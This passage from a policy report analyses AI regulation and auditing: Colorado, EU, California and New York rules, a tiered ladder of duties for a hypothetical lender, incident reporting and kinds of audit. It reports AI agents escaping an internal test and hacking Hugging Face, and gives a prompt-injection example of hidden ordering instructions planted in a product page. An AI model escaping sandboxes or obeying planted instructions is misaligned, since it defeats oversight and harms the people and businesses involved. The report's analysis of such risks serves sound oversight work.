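- **Within 30 days of an adverse outcome,** it must describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language, and explain how to get more information and what rights the person has.
- **On request,** it must provide a way to correct wrong personal data and an opportunity for human review, the latter "to the extent commercially reasonable".
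- **For three years,** it must keep records that demonstrate compliance.

The act does not require audits or impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the work in the first year.

Companies have had little time to learn the details. The attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and the version discussed at a hearing in late October was still an interim draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw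 pointed out that this promise would not bind it later.

### A ladder of duties

Because each trigger has different weaknesses, a law can combine several and set different levels of duty instead of only deciding who is covered. The tiers below depend first on how a system is used and then on how many people it affects, and an incident can move a system to a higher tier. The cut-offs are illustrative.

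| Duty | Which systems | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Internal tools with no influence on a listed decision | Follow the general law |
| Registration | Systems that deal with the public but influence no listed decision, and listed systems whose developer claims an exemption | File a short entry giving the purpose, the vendor and the number of people affected |
| Self-assessment | Systems that influence listed decisions about fewer than 1,000 people a year | Answer set questions, test the system and keep the results |
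| Limited audit | The same, for 1,000 to 10,000 people | Have an outside auditor review the self-assessment and check a sample of records |
| Full audit | The same, for more than 10,000 people | Have an outside auditor test the system and its records thoroughly and give a positive opinion |

A confirmed serious incident would move a system up one step. Systems used for very grave decisions that are hard to reverse, such as ranking intensive-care patients, should go straight to a full audit regardless of the numbers. Registration costs little and is important because without it a regulator can't tell how many systems belong on each step or whether the cut-offs are sensible.

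### One lender with three systems

A hypothetical lender with 400 employees does business in Colorado and in an EU country. It buys all three of its AI systems from vendors. A credit-scoring model assesses 30,000 loan applicants a year, a CV screener ranks 2,000 people applying for 60 jobs, and a chatbot answers questions from 200,000 customers.

| System | Ladder | EU AI Act | Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|---|
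| Credit-scoring model | Full audit | High-risk from December 2027 | Covered |
| CV screener | Limited audit | High-risk from December 2027 | Covered |
| Chatbot | Registration | Not high-risk, but customers must be able to tell that it is AI | Exempt if nobody intends it for lending decisions and its terms of use forbid them |

If a full audit costs $150,000 and a limited one $50,000, this lender would pay about $200,000 in audit fees under the ladder, compared with $450,000 if the law required full audits of everything. The chatbot gets the lightest duty even though it reaches by far the most people. If the lender let it tell customers whether they qualified for a loan, the chatbot would be influencing credit decisions. The lender would then have to move it up the ladder and could lose the Colorado exemption.

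In the EU, the vendors have to show that the credit model and the CV screener meet the Act's requirements. The lender has to follow the vendors' instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and tell applicants that it uses them. Before using the credit model, it must also assess how that use could affect people's fundamental rights. The Omnibus lets it reuse parts of its data-protection assessment. Most private employers don't need a fundamental rights assessment for a CV screener. With 400 staff, the lender is too big to be a small or medium-sized enterprise. It might qualify as a "small mid-cap", a category the Omnibus added, but the relief for that group goes mainly to developers. If the vendor launched the credit model before the high-risk duties began and has not significantly changed it since, those duties may not apply.

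In Europe, a lender that trained its own credit model instead of buying one, and put it into service, would become the provider and take on the vendor's duties as well as its own. Under Colorado's act, a company that builds a system only for internal use does not count as a developer, though it still has a deployer's duties.

If the lender refuses 40% of loan applications and hires 60 of its 2,000 job applicants, Colorado's rules will require it to send notices to 12,000 people refused loans and 1,940 rejected job applicants a year, assuming the act covers all of them. Federal law already requires lenders to explain credit refusals, and the act accepts that notice if it also contains what Colorado requires. But the lender could send every notice on time without ever comparing approval rates between groups, so a bias in the model could go unnoticed. Colorado's anti-discrimination law would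 still apply, but someone would have to discover the bias before the law could be enforced.

### How definitions invite avoidance

If a law covered only decisions made without a human, the lender could avoid it, without changing anything for applicants, by hiring one clerk to confirm whatever the credit model recommended. With 30,000 applications spread over 250 working days, the clerk would have 120 files a day, or one every four minutes, and could approve the model's choices without opening most of the files. New York City's hiring law has a related weakness, since its coverage depends on how heavily an employer relies on the tool.

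Colorado's wording is harder to get around because coverage depends on whether the system's output affected the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. A lender that adds a clerk is still covered by the act. When an applicant asks for human review, the reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overrule the system, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output.

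The weak point is a requirement that the output be a "non-de minimis" factor, meaning more than trivial. The attorney general's office invited comment on both a low and a high threshold, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). With a high threshold, the lender could argue that the score is only one of a dozen items on the loan officer's screen. The October draft included a presumption of material influence. Crenshaw wanted it narrowed, while the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups pressed for stronger rules overall.

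A regulator could settle such disputes with an experiment. Loan officers would decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score, and the regulator would compare their decisions with those on similar applications where they could see it. If the decisions differ much, the score influences them, whatever the lender calls it. How often officers agree with the model is weaker evidence, because a careful officer and a good model would often agree anyway.

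Vendors can also redesign or relabel a product to avoid coverage. Colorado exempts tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer, so a vendor might replace its credit score with a summary that always puts missed payments first. In the EU, a vendor might describe a CV filter as preparatory. The Omnibus's product safety rules offer a possible remedy. They apply first according to a component's intended purpose, but they also cover any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if the developer calls it a convenience feature. A lending law could likewise cover every system that measurably changes who gets credit.

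Companies could also avoid size thresholds by splitting up. A lender with 12,000 applicants could divide them between two subsidiaries, each of which would need only a limited audit instead of a full one. To prevent this, the law should apply the thresholds to the combined total for all companies under common control that use the same system.

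## Writing the reporting duties

After defining which companies it covers, a law has to state what they must report, to whom and when. A system can require up to six kinds of report over its life: an entry in a register, an impact assessment, a disclosure before release, notices to the people it affects, incident reports and periodic updates. Legislators have written several of these duties mainly for developers, so a law aimed at lenders or employers has to adapt them.

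### Before anyone uses the system

A register entry is the shortest report. Under Article 49 of the EU AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk system must register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. The entry gives the vendor's contact details, the system's purpose, a brief description of its inputs and logic, and the countries where it is on sale. Most entries are public, but those on policing and border control go into a restricted part of the database. Public authorities must also register their own use of a system, while private companies generally need not. The database could therefore list a credit model without listing the banks that use it. If a register is meant to help a regulator find deployers, it needs to include their names and the number of people each system affects.

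New York will register companies instead of systems. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the statement to name the developer, its offices, its main owners and three contact people. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if something material changes. Registration has already opened, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

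An impact assessment goes further, because the company has to think about what the system might do to people. When the EU's delayed high-risk rules start, Article 27 will require the lender from the last section to assess its credit model before first using it. The lender must describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the model
- which groups of people the model may affect, and the specific harms they could suffer
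- who will oversee the model
- what the lender will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain

The lender sends the results to a national regulator on a standard template and updates the assessment when the facts change. It does not have to publish anything, so a rejected applicant will probably never see the assessment.

California's privacy agency lets companies keep most of the paperwork. Its regulations, in force since January 2026, require a business to assess the risks before it starts using automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions such as hiring. The business weighs the benefits against the risks to people's privacy and records its safeguards and the system's logic. It has until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026 and continue. It then sends the agency a short annual filing, first due on 1 April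 2028, with the number of assessments and an executive's attestation that the business did them. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full documents, which the business must provide within 30 days. The agency therefore has less to read, but it has to know which businesses to ask. If the lender hired in California, its CV screener could be covered. Most of its data on consumer loans would be exempt, because a federal financial privacy law already governs it.

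### Disclosure before release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has the most detailed rules on what frontier developers publish with a new model. Every frontier developer must post a transparency report by the time it releases a model. The report covers basic facts such as release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. New York copied these requirements almost word for word.

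Reporting duties are partly meant to inform later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to require. The government trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check it.

A company that writes its own rules can also dispute what they mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its published framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". In September the same group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated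 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither allegation proves a violation. A regulator can enforce "we test for X before release and publish the score" much more easily than "we apply appropriate safeguards".

Both states let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This rule is worth copying, but it would be stronger if the regulator had the right to see the original on request, because otherwise the developer alone decides whether a bad test result is a trade secret.

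### Notice to the people affected

Notices go to the people with the most at stake. Colorado and the EU will both require the lender to notify applicants. In the EU, Article 86 also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in it. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require businesses to explain, before using a system, how it works and how to opt out where the rules allow it. Businesses may leave out trade secrets.

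A notice can comply with a loosely worded law and still be useless. A rejected applicant learns almost nothing from "We may use automated tools to assess applications", but could act on "Our model lowered your score because of two missed payments in 2025; tell us within 30 days if that record is wrong". A law can require notices like the second by listing what each must contain: the main reasons, the data behind them, and how to correct the data or reach a person who can change the decision.

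### Reporting incidents

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to report such an incident. A deployer such as the lender must tell the vendor immediately, and then the regulator. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the separate deadlines for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones.

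| Rule | Who reports to whom | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer to a suitable authority, such as the police | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Frontier developer to the new state office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
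| RAISE Act | Frontier developer to a suitable authority | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendor to the national regulator | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incident | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
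| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how long it is. Suppose a developer's engineers have good reason to suspect an incident on 4 March, and an internal inquiry confirms it on 20 March. New York's deadline would fall on 7 March. California's runs from "discovering" the incident, so the developer could argue that it had until 4 April. New York's wording is better because a slow inquiry does not postpone the report.

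A reporting deadline applies only if the event counts as an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether OpenAI had to report this under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the hack met any of the fourth category's conditions.

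California officials reached a firmer conclusion. At a hearing in August, a deputy director at the state's emergency office told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended wider incident reporting, the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

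Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the definition requires a report only if a model deceived its developer, which nobody can tell until someone has investigated. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. They accept a wide definition because the reports are short. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use.

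A short early notice followed by a fuller report is probably best. The EU's scheme for general-purpose models works like this, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the problem is resolved. The final report on a hack like OpenAI's could answer the questions Arnold and Llerena list, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether there had been earlier warnings.

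### Periodic updates

A company also has to keep its reports current. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California's privacy rules require companies to review each risk assessment at least every three years and to update it within 45 days of a material change.

Large frontier developers must also send California's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. New York has the same rule, except that its office must agree to any change in the schedule. Both states keep these summaries confidential. The wording "any assessment" is a weakness, because a developer that assesses less has less to report. Arnold and Llerena recommend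 minimum requirements for the assessments, so that developers don't gain by skipping them.

For a lender, the most useful update might be a few numbers: how many people applied, what share of each group the lender approved, how often staff overruled the model and how many complaints the lender upheld. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act already requires many American mortgage lenders to file a similar report every year, which lists each application with its outcome and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex.

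### What reports add to audits

An auditor who visits once a year can miss a fault that appears in March and disappears in June. Even when the auditor finds a fault, one company's records may not show how widespread it is. Suppose a scoring model wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000. A lender with 30,000 applicants would see about three such cases and might mistake them for clerical errors. If 40 lenders of that size use the same model and report their cases, the regulator would see about 120, all involving the same vendor.

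This only works if the reports reach someone who can combine them. New York's office may pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies, but Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing the summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

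However, report counts are a poor way to rank companies, because a company that detects a smaller share of its incidents can report fewer even if it has more. A lender that detects half its incidents and reports ten has had about 20, while one that detects only 5% and reports two has had about 40. Even a well-resourced developer can be slow to notice an incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Reports also give only the company's own account of events.

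### Why reporting fails, and what helps

Companies under-report when a report brings bad publicity and silence has no consequences. A regulator can make silence riskier by collecting information from other people. California and New York both let members of the public report incidents, so a victim like Hugging Face can report what the developer has not. For lenders, the regulator could compare incident reports with customers' complaints and ask about any that don't match. It could also publish totals for the industry without naming companies that report promptly, so that they get less bad publicity for reporting.

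Employees often learn of problems first, so it is important to protect those who report them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer on another team who sees a falsified log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has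 no section on whistleblowers. A law for lenders should protect anyone who works with the system, including loan officers, contractors and the vendor's staff, and let them go straight to the regulator.

In Europe too, DLA Piper (2025) reported wide industry criticism that many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident are undefined or unclear. The European Commission's draft guidance gives examples of malfunctions, which according to Hunton include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Numerical thresholds would be clearer still. A lending law might require a report whenever a fault probably changed the outcome for 50 or more applicants, or whenever the approval ratio between two groups fell below 0.80 for a full quarter. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the regulator also needs the power to add events it failed to foresee.

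Filings go unread mostly because regulators have too few people to read them. If 500 lenders each filed a 30-page assessment, one official reading 60 pages a day would need 250 working days to read them all. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, which gives it a way to pay for readers. A regulator can also ask for numbers in a standard format, use software to flag unusual filings, and read those in full along with a random sample of the rest.

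Standard formats also help prevent boilerplate, because a company has to answer a question like "How many decisions did staff overrule last quarter?" with a number, not a statement about its commitment to fairness. When a law requires prose, small differences in the law's wording may matter. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one.

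Publication can also help attackers. If a lender reveals which inputs fool its fraud checks, fraudsters can use them. The usual answer, which both states have adopted, is to exempt incident reports from public-records law and publish anonymised totals each year. California's first annual report is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. But knowing that there were three incidents doesn't help other companies protect themselves. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. A law could let the regulator share technical details with companies at risk immediately and publish a fuller account once they have fixed the weakness.

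## Choosing the kind of audit

Under the ladder of duties described earlier, the lender with 30,000 loan applicants a year would need a full audit of its credit model, but that requirement doesn't settle what the auditor should examine. An auditor might read the lender's policies, compare approval rates between groups, or try to break into the server. If the law lets the lender choose, it will probably pick whichever audit is easiest to pass, and a model that treats one group unfairly could pass both the policy review and the break-in test.

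*AI assessments*, a policy paper from the accountants' body ACCA and the audit firm EY, sorts audits into governance, conformity and performance, and notes that these categories overlap. Someone drafting a mandate needs finer categories, because the evidence varies so much within each of these. In the table below, a clean result means the answer to the question was yes for the version and period the auditor examined.

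| Kind of audit | Question it answers | Evidence it needs | What a clean result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system audit | Does the company have working procedures for controlling its AI? | Policies, risk registers, minutes, staff interviews | How any one model behaves |
| Legal compliance audit | Did the company do what a given law requires? | Notices, logs, contracts, complaint files | Harms the law does not address |
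| Conformity assessment of a product | Does the product meet the requirements for sale? | Technical documentation, design records, test results | How buyers will use it |
| Statistical bias audit | Are selection or error rates similar enough across groups? | Decisions or scores, with each person's group | Whether the decisions are right |
| Performance and robustness testing | Does the system get enough cases right, including awkward ones? | Test cases with known answers | How it handles cases unlike the test set |
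| Red-teaming | Did the system withstand the attacks the testers tried? | A working copy of the system, skilled attackers, time | Whether other attacks would succeed |
| Security assessment | Do the safeguards keep intruders away from the system and its data? | Access logs, network settings, code, attempted break-ins | Whether authorised use causes harm |
| Audit of real-world outcomes | Did people fare acceptably after the system dealt with them? | Follow-up records and a comparison group | Harms that take longer to appear |

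### How a clean result can mislead

A compliance audit checks only what the law requires. Under Colorado's act, it would cover the lender's notices but not its approval rates.

A statistical bias audit compares the rates at which different groups are selected but does not test whether the decisions make sense. A CV screener that picked candidates by lottery would select every group at about the same rate and pass. The audit also covers only the groups on its list. New York City's audit uses categories such as race, ethnicity and sex, as ACCA and EY note, so a screener that rejected most applicants over 55 could also pass.

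Performance testing would expose the lottery, provided the auditor chooses a sensible measure. Suppose a hospital's triage tool assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 100 need urgent care. It misses 40 of those 100 and wrongly flags 160 other patients. With 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, the tool is 98% accurate, yet it misses 40% of the urgent cases. The auditor should therefore report missed urgent cases separately. Robustness testing repeats the test with worse inputs, such as misspelt symptoms or a missing blood-pressure reading, because real hospital records contain both.

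Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and Bogen distinguishes two reasons for doing it. To discover unforeseen harms, a company needs a broad range of testers who can use the system freely in realistic situations. To test whether a known safeguard holds, it may do better with specialists who follow a set protocol and count how often they get past it. "We red-teamed the agent" could mean either, so the report should state which. A security assessment covers routine matters that red-teamers may skip, such as whether a former employee can still log in.

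An audit of real-world outcomes comes closest to measuring what the public cares about, but it is slow and the evidence is often incomplete. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have, so a model that turns away good borrowers can still have an excellent repayment record. To find out, the lender can approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and follow them for a year or two, though some of these loans will go bad. A hospital can detect wrongful refusals more easily, because patients whom a triage tool wrongly sent home may come back.

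Bogen places assessments on a scale from exploratory to specific. Specific tests are good at forcing action, because a ratio of 0.75 against a limit of 0.80 is hard to dispute, but an auditor who runs only specific tests will miss harms that nobody has identified yet. Bogen also wants evaluators to set the acceptable range before the test and disclose which version they tested. Both rules are easy to write into law, and without them a company can see its score and then decide it was good enough.

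### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. It applies to organisations that provide or use AI products, so both the lender and its vendor could seek a certificate. A certifier visiting the lender would ask who is responsible for the credit model, how the lender assesses risks, whether staff follow the written procedure and what happened after the last complaint. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter visit each year.

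None of this sets how good the model has to be. Suppose the lender's procedure is to calculate its approval ratio every quarter and send anything below 0.80 to a risk committee. One quarter the ratio is 0.72. The committee meets, notes that a replacement model will arrive next year, accepts the risk and signs the minutes. The lender has followed its procedure, but the model goes on refusing one group far more often than another. A sceptical certifier could question the committee's reasoning but couldn't hold it to a minimum ratio, because the standard doesn't set one.

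The certifier also examines only a sample of the company's systems, so it may never open the credit model's file. A certificate applies only to a stated scope, which could be a single subsidiary.

The certificate still has value. A lender with 80 AI systems can't pay for outside tests of them all, and good internal routines can catch faults between audits and produce the logs and test results that other auditors need. A mandate could reasonably allow the certificate for lower-risk systems, but allowing it in place of a bias audit of the credit model would be a mistake.

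### The two routes in the EU's AI Act

EU law requires the provider (the developer) to carry out a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out two procedures.

Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, then checks the system's technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk AI. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. The vendor of the lender's credit model could do all this with its own staff.

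Under the other procedure, a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for such work, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can demand further tests, run its own and inspect the training data. Which procedure applies depends on the type of system:

| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses either one |
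| Biometric system whose provider has not, or for which none exist | Notified body |
| Every other use listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit | Internal control |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added |

If a biometric system must be assessed by a notified body and will be used by the police or immigration authorities, a public supervisor does the assessment instead. The Omnibus amended Article 43, but regulated products keep the procedure in their own law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the final deal.

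Under the EU AI Act, whether a system needs a self-check or an assessment by a notified body has little to do with how much harm it can do. A CV screener needs only a self-check, which the Act calls internal control, even if it ranks a million applicants. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

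Buyers can often tell which procedure a vendor used from the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, because if a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the mark. They should also ask about later changes. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but VDE, a German testing organisation, notes an exception for changes the provider planned and documented beforehand. A model that keeps learning within limits set at the start may therefore never need a second assessment.

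### AIUC-1 and SOC 2 for AI agents

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text or scores. A purchasing agent, for example, might search suppliers' websites, compare prices and place orders. It may have spent the money before anyone notices a mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that one wrong action can set off others in connected systems.

In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a private certification for such agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. They deal with risks that older certificates leave out, such as unauthorised actions and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. For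 example, a dishonest supplier could hide the words "always order from this seller" in a product page.

An audit firm reviews the company's evidence once a year, while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, describes the tests as thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* likewise limits BSI's role to auditing policies, processes and operational controls.

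AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, which suits products that change often. If an update introduces a fault at a random time, an annual test that can detect it will come six months later on average, and a quarterly test about six weeks later. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results.

Zeltser also finds weaknesses in the design. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Its founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it would lose money on bad agents. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, weakens that reply in *AIUC-1 Explained*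 by noting that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk. Part of the commission is contingent, so heavy claims could presumably still cost AIUC money.

SOC 2 is older and much better known. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes it as a report in which a licensed accountant examines a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type II report covers how well security controls worked over six to twelve months, according to *What is the AIUC-1 standard*, a guide by the software vendor Fini. For an AI purchasing agent, a SOC 2 audit could confirm that only authorised staff can raise the spending limit, but it would not normally reveal whether a hidden instruction could lead the agent to ignore that limit.

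In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs the two. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. Desai, whose firm does this kind of work, called the pairing promising but warned that customers can mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement.

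The AICPA has also proposed adding AI to SOC 2. The draft would point auditors to issues such as model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The comment period closes on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. SOC 2 auditors would still mainly examine a company's controls against manipulation, whereas AIUC-1's testers try to manipulate the AI system themselves.

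### How firm a conclusion to require

A mandate also has to specify how thorough the work must be. Accountants offer three standard kinds of engagement. Suppose the lender has published an approval ratio of 0.82 for its personal loans in 2027.

| Engagement | What the auditor does | Sample conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, for instance by testing controls, checking the log against applicants' files and redoing the calculation | "In our opinion, the published ratio of 0.82 is correct in all material respects." |
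| Limited assurance | Mostly questions staff and looks for odd patterns, and digs further if something seems wrong | "Based on our work, nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the published ratio is materially wrong." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out steps agreed in advance and reports the facts | "We recalculated the ratio from the lender's log and obtained 0.82. We compared 60 log entries with applicants' files and found two differences. We give no opinion." |

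The "limited audit" and "full audit" on the ladder of duties correspond to limited and reasonable assurance. Agreed-upon procedures provide no assurance, so readers must decide whether two differences in 60 matter. These procedures suit a mandate where the regulator chooses the steps and has staff who can interpret the results. If the law doesn't specify the type of engagement, readers may mistake a list of completed steps for a clean opinion.

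No fixed sample size separates limited from reasonable assurance, but checking more files lets an auditor rule out lower error rates. If an auditor draws *n* files at random and finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 ÷ *n*. This limit is roughly 5% for 60 files and 1% for 300.

American accountants call reasonable-assurance work an "examination" and limited-assurance work a "review". SOC 2 is an examination. The AICPA's standards board had proposed stronger rules on evidence and risk assessment for these engagements but had not issued a final version by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

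Some claims, such as "our chatbot is safe", are too vague for any level of assurance. A German standard, IDW PS 861, gives the auditor something more specific to examine. As ACCA and EY describe it, this is management's written description of the AI system, with comments on how the system meets chosen criteria. The standard provides for an adequacy audit, which covers the design of the controls, and an effectiveness audit, which covers whether they worked in practice. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale of assurance for frontier developers.

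### Matching the audit to the risk

An audit should be chosen according to the harm that matters most and the evidence that would reveal it. If the budget allowed only one audit per system, a CV screener should get a bias audit, a medical triage tool should get performance testing, and a purchasing agent should get red-teaming. Red-teaming fits agreed-upon procedures well, because testers can report exactly which attacks they tried but cannot give assurance about attacks they didn't think of.

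| System | Risk | Kind of audit | What the auditor would examine | Suitable engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | It rejects one group far more often | Statistical bias audit | A year of rankings, by group | Reasonable assurance |
| | It ranks people on things unrelated to the job | Performance testing | Rankings of CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged | Agreed-upon procedures |
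| | Rejected applicants get no notice or human review | Legal compliance audit | A sample of rejections and review requests | Limited assurance |
| Medical triage tool | It misses urgent patients | Performance and robustness testing, besides any conformity assessment before sale | Missed urgent cases, including those with incomplete records | Reasonable assurance |
| | It works worse in this hospital than in the vendor's tests | Audit of real-world outcomes | Returns and deaths within 30 days among patients it ranked as low priority | Limited assurance |
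| Purchasing agent | A supplier's hidden text steers its orders | Red-teaming, repeated quarterly | Planted instructions in web pages, emails and invoices | Agreed-upon procedures |
| | An intruder steals its payment credentials | Security assessment, such as SOC 2 | Access rights, stored passwords and login records | Reasonable assurance |
| | It overspends and nobody notices | Management-system audit | Who sets its limits, who reviews its orders and how often | Limited assurance |

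## Carrying out an audit, step by step

Suppose the lender's CV screener ranked 2,000 applicants for 60 jobs last year. The ladder of duties would require only a limited audit, but the lender is worried about lawsuits and orders a full one. It hires an outside firm to find out whether the screener treats men and women alike and whether it can handle unusual CVs.

Auditors have no agreed procedure for this work. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) published their own in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. In their procedure, the auditor scopes the system, reviews the company's documents, verifies the evidence, publishes a report and issues a certificate. They all work for BABL AI, which has carried out bias audits under New York City's hiring law since 2022, so they know the practical problems but also profit from the demand for audits.

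### Before the tests

The firm starts by **checking for conflicts of interest** with both the lender and the vendor. Ties to the vendor are easy to overlook because the lender pays the bill. A firm that helped design the screener should turn the work down. If the ties are weaker, the firm has to decide whether contract terms give enough protection.

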